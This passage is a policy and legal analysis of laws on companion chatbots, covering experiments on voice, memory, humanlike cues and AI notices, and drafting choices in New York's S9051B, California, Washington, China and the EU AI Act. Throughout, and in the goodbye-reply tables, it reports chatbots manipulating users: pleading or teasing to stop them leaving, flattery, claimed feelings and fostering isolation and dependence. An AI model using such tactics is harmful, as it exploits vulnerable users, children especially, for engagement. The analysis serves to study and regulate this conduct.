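A realistic voice is easier to define, and lawmakers might expect it to make users more attached than text does. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text only, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

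Participants who used voice ended the month slightly less dependent than those who used text, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging voice. They were also slightly less lonely. Both differences faded among people who talked for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

The results also depend on an adjustment for daily use, which the voices changed. People spent 4.35 minutes a day on text and 6.16 on the engaging voice, so holding time constant removes part of the voices' effect. Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people, but the researchers did not assign how long anyone talked, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was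 better or worse than using no chatbot.

Fang and colleagues suggest that text may let people imagine whatever voice they like. Text replies also contained more empathy than spoken ones. Banning realistic voices could therefore move users to text chat that is no safer and slightly worse on some measures.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google on more superficial features. Researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of a chatbot, and each person talked with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. One set of changes gave the chatbot a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and a varying reply speed. Another made it warmer and had it ask personal follow-up questions. Each set raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot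 was by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Together they raised ratings by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so combining them had no extra effect on this measure.

People also sent more messages to the most human-like version. But they did not trust it more, either in a questionnaire or in a game where they chose how many points to give the AI. The results varied by country, with Brazilians reporting more trust in the human-like versions and Japanese participants reacting badly to one of them. These national differences are tentative because each version had only about 100 people per country, and people may trust a chatbot differently during a crisis than in a short chat about food.

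Memory is another proposed target for regulation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that regulators should cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. The four-week British experiment gives this idea little support. Its researchers randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. These participants clearly noticed the memory and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but they became barely more attached to it. Participants also found warm models more personalised, even when the models had no memory. Four weeks may be too short to show the effects of storing years of personal conversations.

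### Effects that build up through ordinary use

Some effects appeared even though the chatbot had no special companion feature and no instructions to act as an emotional supporter. Shi and colleagues used the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial to compare whom participants wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after it. Among those who had daily personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The shift was smaller among people who chose their own topics and negligible among those who discussed impersonal ones.

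The same trial's results depended on the measure. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A regulator who looked only at dependence scores would have missed the change in whom people wanted to confide in, although people may not act on their stated preferences.

Even one conversation can shift these preferences. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

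Other results are less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, but lonelier people did not. Loneliness alone may therefore be a poor guide to which users need protection.

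### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Many chatbot laws require an AI notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and some saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including its goal of persuading them.

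In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a label saying it was an AI moved a statistically equivalent 13.1 points. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot. At least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Revealing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points and lowered warmth ratings by 5 points. The experiment measured warmth after one short political conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about attachment to a companion chatbot.

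A label can matter more when people are unsure who wrote a message. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found supportive messages less empathetic once they learned that an AI had written them. But in a live chat, people can see a chatbot as human-like even when they know it is an AI. Before their main experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries who had just talked with a chatbot. All of them knew it was an AI, and the researchers had barred it from claiming to be human, yet 68% still rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious. The survey had no comparison group without a notice, so it is unclear whether the notice reduced these figures.

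Knowing that the listener is a machine may even encourage people to confide in it. In the three studies on choosing a source of support, people expected an AI to judge them much less than a human would and to keep their secrets better. The expected lack of judgement was one of the two strongest predictors of whom they chose. A reminder that the listener is a machine could therefore reassure a user who is about to share something private, though this is an inference because the studies did not test reminders. Confiding more may also not be good for users. In a survey reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), using a chatbot for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing among people who disclosed more, though unhappier people may have more to disclose.

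These experiments tested notices at the start of a conversation or labels that stayed on the screen. None tested reminders that interrupt a long emotional conversation every half hour or every few hours. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who warned that such reminders could distress isolated users, expect the risk to depend on the subject of the conversation (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Until someone tests periodic reminders, neither the benefit lawmakers expect nor the harm the two researchers fear will have direct support.

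Children felt less close to the plainer chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study, but that chatbot said AI has no feelings as part of its reply, and the rest of the reply was also less intimate. A notice placed above a chatbot that still says "I care" has not shown the same effect.

### Which features the evidence supports listing

| Feature | What the experiments found | Case for a feature-level rule |
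|---|---|---|
| Teaser after a goodbye | People stayed about six times as long | Strong |
| Plea or guilt after a goodbye | People stayed more than twice as long | Strong |
| Flattery | More wish to return, less willingness to repair a conflict | Good evidence, but hard to define |
| Claimed feelings and promises of loyalty | More attachment, as part of a warm style | Plausible, but untested separately |
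| Realistic voice | More daily use, but slightly less dependence than with text | Weak |
| Memory of earlier chats | Little change in attachment | Weak |
| Name, avatar and informal tone | Slightly more human-like, no gain in trust | Weak |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | No meaningful change in persuasion or warmth | Weak as protection against attachment |

A list of regulated design features would do best to start with how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. Researchers changed only that reply and found that some versions kept people in the conversation. The rule should cover teasers, which hint at something the user would miss by leaving, as well as sad pleas to stay, because teasers were the most effective tactic.

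Whether to target chatbots' claims to have feelings is a harder choice. These claims are easy to spot in a transcript, but no experiment reviewed here removed them from a warm chatbot and left everything else unchanged. If attachment comes from the overall style, a chatbot that never says "I miss you" could create just as much attachment through humour, attention and follow-up questions. A legislature might still ban such claims because they are false, whatever their effect on attachment.

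A list of restricted features cannot prevent the gradual shift towards confiding in AI, because the shift appeared with an ordinary chatbot that had no special feature to remove. It depended on what people talked about and how often. To prevent it, lawmakers would have to require firms to track how their users change over time, or to limit use.

The table's weak cases for targeting a feature are based on adults studied for a few weeks. The long trials did not include children, and the one study that did used written transcripts. Because children have more to lose if a warm style proves harmful, a legislature could reasonably act on weaker evidence for them than for adults. Most of the experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are older than the models people use now. A voice that made little difference in 2025 may make more once it can laugh, hesitate and interrupt like a person,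 so the features with weak cases are worth retesting as products change.

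## Writing a ban on named design features

A drafter who has chosen a target, such as pleas to stay, must also decide which products the ban covers, whom it protects, exactly what it names, what counts as a breach, which exceptions it allows and what the penalties are. The most ambitious attempt so far is New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" to people under 18. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text as passed, sets a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report of 1 June and an approval memo that may change the date.

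### Which products the ban covers

Drafters have defined chatbots by what the maker intended, by how people use them and by what they can do. New York's 2025 companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, defines them by the maker's intention. According to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, the law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and holding a continuing personal dialogue. The law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help.

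California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance (quoted in VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*).

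The two exemptions apply differently to ChatGPT. In New York, OpenAI can argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, and a teenager confiding in it every night does not change that purpose. In California, the same teenager's use defeats the exemption because it is for something other than assistance. The remaining question there is whether ChatGPT can meet a social need, which is hard to deny when many people already go to it for comfort.

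S9051B closes the gap in New York by basing coverage on what a chatbot can do. It covers any generative AI with a text or voice interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It uses the 2025 law's definition of a companion but drops the "primarily designed and marketed for" exemption. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

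The Senate's version of Washington's AI companion law, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), takes a middle course. It exempts business bots unless they sustain a relationship with the user and are likely to provoke emotional responses. It also excludes general-purpose models unless a firm offers them as companions or they "behave as" companions.

| Text | What decides coverage | ChatGPT, on a plain reading |
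|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | What the maker designed and marketed it for | Probably outside |
| California, SB 243 | What people use it for and whether it can meet social needs | Probably covered |
| Washington, Senate bill | Whether it behaves as a companion | Covered for some users |
| New York, S9051B | Whether it can talk about anything beyond a fixed purpose | Covered |

No court has yet confirmed any of these readings, and each test has a weakness. A maker can rewrite its marketing to suit the 2025 law. The Washington test follows the harm most closely, but an operator may not know whether the law covers it until it has studied its users' conversations. An investigator can easily apply the S9051B test by asking a coding assistant about a break-up and seeing whether it replies, but an assistant that replies loses its exemption even if no child has ever confided in it.

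China moved in the opposite direction from New York, narrowing its measures on human-like AI services. The draft, published in December 2025, covered products that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The final version covers only sustained emotional interaction. It therefore applies to an app that someone talks to every evening as a friend, but not to an assistant that offers one kind word about a bad exam. As in Washington, a general-purpose chatbot could be covered or not, depending on the user.

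### Whom the ban protects

S9051B protects minors, but its wording also affects adults. An operator may offer a listed feature only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to check the user's age. Under a rule based only on "actual knowledge", a company could have avoided the ban by never asking users' ages. The duty to check prevents this, but it also means that a 60-year-old who refuses the check gets the same version as a child.

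The age check has its own rules until the attorney general writes fuller ones. A company can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that does not use government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. It must delete the data immediately after the check unless another law requires it to keep them.

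Other states require less. The Washington bill's special protections for children apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the product at minors. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), most state companion laws also apply when the provider has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

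For adults, legislators have mostly required only notices and crisis protocols, even though most of the experimental evidence on chatbots' warmth and pleas to stay comes from adults. One reason is that an adult may want, and can consent to, a chatbot that plays a jealous lover. Restrictions on what adults may read are also harder to defend in an American court.

### Which features the ban names

New York's list and Washington's list overlap less than one might expect from two laws passed in the same year for the same purpose.

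| Behaviour | New York, S9051B | Washington, Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming human | Suggesting it is a person, is alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about being a machine | Claiming to be human, to users of any age |
| Relationships | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Imitating a romantic partner |
| Praise and opinion | Flattery, sycophancy, personal opinions, emotional appeals | Excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use |
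| Feelings and memory | Unprompted questions about emotions; use of older personal information | No equivalent |
| Leaving and returning | No specific item | Simulated distress when the user wants to leave; prompts to come back for support; discouraging breaks |
| Other people | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance; encouraging secrecy from parents |
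| Money | No specific item | Gifts or purchases presented as necessary to the relationship |

S9051B also lists content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse, sexually explicit material, and replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety limits. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Washington's bill covers sexual content and suicide in separate provisions. Its list of "manipulative engagement techniques" follows the word "including", so the eight items are examples and a court could add others.

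The lists differ because their drafters had different harms in mind. Most of New York's items describe a chatbot that seems to be a person, while most of Washington's describe one that uses a bond to get time, money or exclusive attention from the user. The evidence reviewed earlier fits Washington's approach better, because researchers have linked replies that obstruct a user's attempt to leave with longer use, but have not isolated the effect of a chatbot claiming to have feelings.

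S9051B began as an even stricter ban on chatbots seeming human. As first introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have stopped them from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. A homework helper would have had to write "This system can explain that". Legislators dropped the ban. An investigator could have enforced it with a simple text search, but nearly every reply by nearly every chatbot would have violated it.

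They also restructured the list. In the original, personal opinions, emotional questions and memory were examples of simulating companionship, so an operator could have argued that its chatbot's opinion of a film did not simulate companionship. The final version removes that argument by making each a separate item. Another edit broadened the flattery item, which had originally applied only to flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final text still defines a "responsible party", a phrase left over from a deleted clause, but never uses it again.

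Some proposals name on-screen features, such as the typing bubbles and avatars covered by the Addictive Design Act, a federal bill. These features attract drafters because they are easy to identify, but the experiments give little reason to expect much from banning them.

China's measures bar providers from offering minors virtual intimate relationships. The ban covers a type of product rather than particular sentences, so a provider cannot avoid it by rewording a chatbot's declaration of love. It is less clear whether the ban covers a character who is only a devoted best friend. British plans refer to "intimate functionalities" without defining them. The phrase could mean sexual conversation, romantic role-play, or remembering secrets and offering comfort. The last of these would include most general-purpose chatbots, and a company could not tell from the phrase alone whether to switch off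 its chatbot's memory.

Besides banning features, almost all of these states require a notice that the user is talking to a machine. New York's 2025 law requires one at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* describes the repeated notice as a way to interrupt extended use. SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Known minors must get a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break. Washington's bill shortens the interval to one hour for minors.

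The California wording is the narrowest of these. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is an AI, so OpenAI may not owe adults any notice. New York's wording requires the same notice for all users, whether or not they need it, and a regulator can check compliance by timing the notices.

### Two features that show where the wording fails

De Freitas and colleagues tested replies to a goodbye. Those replies, and the harmless "I'll miss you, sleep well", show how well the two lists work.

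| Reply to a user who says goodbye | New York, S9051B | Washington, Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll miss you, sleep well" | Banned, as a claim of human emotion | Arguable, as simulated loneliness |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | Banned | Probably banned |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | Probably banned, since it suggests a living character | Arguable |
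| "You're leaving already?" | Unclear | Arguable, as discouraging a break |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Probably allowed | Arguable, as discouraging a break |

New York's list forbids the kind remark at the top of the table, which nobody has shown to keep anyone from leaving. It probably permits the teaser at the bottom, which kept people talking longest, because the teaser expresses no emotion or opinion and implies no relationship. Washington's bill is more likely to cover the teaser because it lists statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". An enforcer would then have to prove that the teaser was designed for that purpose, which is difficult when a model learned the phrase during training.

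A drafter could fix much of this by naming the moment and the kinds of pressure. An invented clause might read:

> After a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, a chatbot shall not ask the user to stay, state or imply that leaving will harm the chatbot, or offer a reward or withheld information as a reason to continue.

This clause bans the teaser but permits "I'll miss you, sleep well" unless a court treats missing someone as harm. It does not cover a drooping avatar or a message sent the next morning.

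S9051B also bans the use of information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if the chatbot obtained it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The aim is to stop a chatbot from building the shared past that makes it feel like a friend. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an objection from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

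The memory rule also does not stop a chatbot from flirting, pleading and flattering for hours without using information from earlier sessions. If a user's favourite band does not count as "personal to the user", the chatbot can also remember it and mention it every day to appear attentive. The text does not define a session, so it is unclear whether closing an app for five minutes starts a new one. Experiments have found that memory has little effect on attachment, so the rule prohibits a useful function for an unproven benefit.

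California's drafters had more exact terms available. A bill analysis by the California Assembly defines "persistent conversational memory" as using information from earlier conversations in later ones. It also describes an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator permanently deletes conversation history within 48 hours. A parent or teenager who didn't want a chatbot to keep past conversations could choose that mode, and the child with the allergy could leave memory on.

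### What counts as a breach

Under S9051B, a feature is unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" in a conversation. No one has to show that the company intended the output or that it harmed the child. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable.

Chatbots generate their words by probability, so a company can make banned replies rarer but cannot rule them out. If a chatbot sent ten million replies a day to minors in New York and 99.99% of them were within the law, it would still send 1,000 banned replies every day.

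The Washington bill requires "reasonable measures" to prohibit manipulative techniques, but only those that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Under that standard, the 1,000 stray replies would be evidence of how good the company's precautions were, and a court would want to know what testing the company had done. California's SB 1119, a chatbot law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, also relies mostly on reasonable measures, together with risk assessments and independent audits.

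Requiring operators only to take adequate measures against banned features protects careful companies, but it makes a breach harder to prove than a flat ban would. In Washington, a transcript containing "Don't leave me" would not be enough. The attorney general would also have to show, from records the operator holds, that the operator's measures were inadequate. As a compromise, a drafter could have the law presume a breach from a banned reply unless the company shows that it had tested for the behaviour and corrected it promptly.

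Vague items cause trouble under either trigger. S9051B does not define flattery, sycophancy or personal opinion. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her organisation's example is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The California analysis narrows one such term by defining "sycophantic" according to the main purpose for which the chatbot validates the user, but an enforcer then has to prove that purpose.

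If a child asks which of her two essay openings is better, "I prefer the second" looks like a banned personal opinion and "The second is clearer" does not, though both give her the same opinion. A company can therefore comply by changing the wording, which leaves the child no better or worse protected.

### Exceptions

S9051B exempts whole products, such as a bank's bot that can discuss only customer service, but it has almost no exceptions for particular uses of a listed feature. A history tutor that plays Abraham Lincoln for a class of 15-year-olds suggests that it is a real human character. A language app whose chatbot plays a waiter similarly suggests that it is a fictional one. Both products have a fixed purpose, but the exemption covers only research, efficiency and technical assistance, and it is uncertain whether teaching qualifies.

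Parents in New York cannot give permission, even if they want a shy 16-year-old to rehearse a difficult conversation with a role-playing chatbot. By contrast, California's law on social media feeds allows a platform to show a minor a personalised feed if a parent consents.

The most serious gap concerns emergencies. S9051B bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. If a boy writes that he has given away his guitar because he will not need it, a good reply would ask whether he is thinking of hurting himself. An operator could defend that question as a direct response, but S9051B does not expressly allow it. The 2025 law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, and S9051B leaves that duty in place. But the 2025 law covers only companions, which probably excludes ChatGPT. A general-purpose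 chatbot may therefore be subject to the ban without the duty that would justify the question.

The invented clause on goodbyes has the same flaw, because a suicidal user may also say goodbye. A drafter would need to add a sentence such as this:

> Nothing in this section prevents a chatbot from responding to signs that a user may be at risk of serious harm, or from using information the user has given to warn them of a danger to their health.

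That sentence would also solve the peanut problem. Companies could abuse it by having a chatbot pretend to worry about a user to keep them talking, so an enforcer would still need to check whether signs of risk were present.

### The penalty

The New York attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation of S9051B, along with damages, repayment of profits and destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The text has no rule for counting violations. If each of the 1,000 stray replies in the earlier example is a violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million a day. If there is one violation for each child given the feature, the maximum depends on how many children received the replies. If the faulty feature is a single violation, the maximum is $25,000. A judge can choose a smaller sum, but a drafter who wants companies to take the law seriously without fearing ruin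 should specify what counts as one violation.

Only the attorney general can sue. Legislators removed provisions from the original bill that would have let injured users sue, including for punitive damages, and would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury if a user harmed themselves after it encouraged them to. SB 243 lets injured people sue, and the law has drawn attention for the size of the claims this could produce, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's bill makes a breach an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, which allows private suits for injury to business or property. A family could therefore more easily recover subscription fees than compensation for a child's distress.

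Private lawsuits increase the number of people looking for violations, which helps when conversations are private. They also make a vague item in a ban riskier for companies, because they cannot count on every plaintiff's lawyer to ignore a phrase like "I'm proud of you," even if they trust the attorney general to do so.

### The industry's objection and the reply

Industry groups argue that these laws cover too much. The think tank ITIF made a general version of this argument before most of the laws passed. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) compares fears that companions are addictive with decades of similar fears about television, video games and social media. ITIF accepts, however, that features resembling gambling, such as loot boxes and virtual rewards, exploit children's inability to recognize manipulation.

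The Business Council argued that the definition in an earlier version of S9051B covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said that the final law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants.

Supporters reply that a product's label does not determine the harm it can do. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet by the advocacy group that helped develop the bill, argues that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same harms as companions. Adam Raine, whose death supporters often cite, was using ChatGPT. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor, cited Raine's case when the Assembly unanimously passed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

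The reply is convincing about scope, because most people who seek emotional support from AI do not use a product sold for it. Most of the list would also require little change to a coding assistant that never claims to love its user.

The objection is stronger against the items banning flattery, opinions and memory, which do affect a maths tutor that praises a good attempt or recalls that a pupil struggled with fractions last week. New York could keep its broad definition and avoid much of the over-inclusion by narrowing those three items. ITIF's analogy with television is weaker, because a television programme cannot respond to a child who says goodbye, but it is a fair warning that lawmakers can mistake heavy use for harm.

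### Does a ban on what a chatbot says restrict free speech?

In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts first consider whether a law regulates speech based on its content. If it does, the state normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test, called strict scrutiny. If the law is content-neutral, it faces an easier test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

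Several items in S9051B look content-based, because an official has to read the chatbot's reply to know whether it contains an opinion or an emotional appeal. A ban on typing bubbles or a limit on using stored data is easier to defend as content-neutral. States also have more freedom to ban misleading commercial speech, which helps them defend a rule against chatbots claiming to be human. That freedom is less useful for banning statements like "I'm proud of you", which few people would call a commercial deception.

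A ban meant to protect children can still face strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied that standard in 2011 when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, because states may keep sexual material from children. That ruling supports S9051B's ban on sexually explicit chats, but states have no comparable power to keep flattery from children.

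All of this assumes that a chatbot's replies are speech. The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case that Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought in a Florida federal court. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* records that Character.AI and Google settled several such suits in January 2026. Garcia's was among them. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it binds no other judge.

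California's SB 976 bars social media platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from a user's data, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged the law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left most of it in force in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court treated the definition of an addictive feed as neutral about content, according to *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The court also held that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that their particular feeds were expressive, because each company's algorithm works differently.

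Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. In August 2026 the trial judge, Davila, refused to suspend the law (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies argued that their feeds carry a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila found that algorithms predicting what will hold a user's attention express no such judgement, and called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies replied that human employees had chosen engagement as the goal, but Davila was not persuaded.

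The reasoning in the feed rulings would help a state defend some chatbot rules. A model that is tuned to keep people talking and agrees with whatever they believe reflects users back to themselves, as a feed does. But a feed arranges other people's posts, and California's law lets a teenager find any of them by searching, while S9051B removes particular sentences from the conversation altogether. The rulings therefore support limits on memory and engagement-driven training more than they support a ban on chatbot opinions.

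Those rulings are also provisional. The three companies asked the Ninth Circuit in September 2026 to block the feed limits, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the companies for a different reason. Writing for the group in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that the law infringes teenagers' own rights by keeping recommended posts from them. The same argument easily extends to a 17-year-old who wants a chatbot's opinion on a poem.

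States won again in October, when the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, found Florida's limits on minors' use of social media likely constitutional. According to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026), the court noted that Truth Social was as likely as Instagram to fall under the law. This suggests that the law did not favour any viewpoint. A law can still be challenged if it doesn't list named features. NetChoice is also fighting an Arkansas law against algorithms and design features that could "cause" suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction, as MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports.

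Required notices raise a separate problem because the Constitution also limits the state's power to make companies speak. On 13 November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring warning messages on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the state is turning websites into its mouthpieces. Courts are usually more lenient when the law requires a short factual statement than when it requires a contested warning. "You are talking to an AI" is a plain fact, so the chatbot notices are easier to defend than a label stating that a product harms mental health.

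Bot Mutiny had found no court decision or enforcement action under S9051B by 30 October 2026, when the law had not yet taken effect. Tech:NYC has said that the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, and its members have the money to sue. The law includes a severability clause, so if a court struck down the ban on personal opinions, New York could still enforce the other provisions, such as the bans on encouraging self-harm and on telling a child to keep secrets from adults.

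## Writing a duty defined by its outcome

New York's S9051B lists what a chatbot may not do in conversation with a child. Under an outcome standard, the drafter does not have to predict every such behaviour, but does have to decide what an enforcer must prove.

An invented case shows how much depends on that decision. Nora, who is 15, talks to a companion chatbot for about two hours every night. It says it missed her, brings up her old quarrels with friends and, when she says goodbye, hints that it has more to tell her. After four months she has stopped seeing two close friends and sleeps badly. The company trained the model on users' ratings of its replies. It tests for sexual content and for replies that encourage suicide, but it has never tested for emotional dependence.

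### What an enforcer has to prove

The strictest form of an outcome-based duty requires an enforcer to show that a user was harmed, while the loosest states only a general duty and leaves courts to decide case by case what it requires.

| Form | What the enforcer must prove | Example | Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | The user suffered harm and the chatbot caused it | An injury lawsuit | Hard, since she may have lost her friends for other reasons |
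| Likely harm | The design will probably cause the harm | EU AI Act; proposed EU KIDS Act | Depends on evidence from many users |
| Foreseeable capability | The company could have expected the chatbot to be able to behave in a listed way | Connecticut | Strong if the behaviour is on the list |
| Reasonable measures | The company's precautions were inadequate | Colorado | Fairly strong, since it never tested for dependence |
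| Duty of care or loyalty | The company was careless, or put its own interests before the user's | Proposals by legal scholars | Depends on how courts read the duty |

Looser wording does not always make a law easier on companies. Connecticut does not require a victim, so a company could break the law there before any child was harmed. A family suing over actual harm needs far more evidence, and Fraser and colleagues note that the money, time and stress of suing can keep victims from holding companies to account.

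Drafters sometimes mix these tests in one line. A US Senate (2026) bill on companion chatbots lists "creating emotional dependency" alongside conduct "reasonably likely" to make a minor believe that the chatbot "is an emotional partner". Read literally, "creating" requires that a child has become dependent, while "reasonably likely" requires only that a child would probably form the belief, which could happen without harm.

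### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union already has an outcome standard for manipulation in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the article's bans could cover a companion chatbot.

Article 5(1)(a) first requires that the AI system use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Nora's chatbot does nothing subliminal, but its teasers exploit her curiosity to keep her from leaving. The company would reply that nobody at the company chose them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which do not bind courts, weaken that defence because they accept that a system can manipulate people without its maker intending it. The message "I missed you"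 is harder to classify because, although it is false, Nora knows she is talking to a machine, so the company can argue that it deceived nobody.

The enforcer must next show distorted behaviour. The technique must aim at, or result in, a material change in someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision that they would not otherwise have made. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues offer this kind of evidence for teasers, which kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer on average than a calm goodbye did. No comparable experiment shows why Nora stopped seeing her friends. She never decided to give them up, but her evenings with the chatbot left less time for them.

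Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the guidelines, enforcers should consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how effects accumulate. Staying 82 seconds longer is the easiest distortion to prove, but it does little harm. Losing sleep and two friends is more serious, but it is difficult to trace to any distortion because the enforcer has to connect hundreds of small delays to that result.

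The Commission evidently thinks an enforcer can make this connection. One of its examples is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with possible harms including suicidal behaviour. But in this example the Commission assumes the causal link that an enforcer would have to prove in court.

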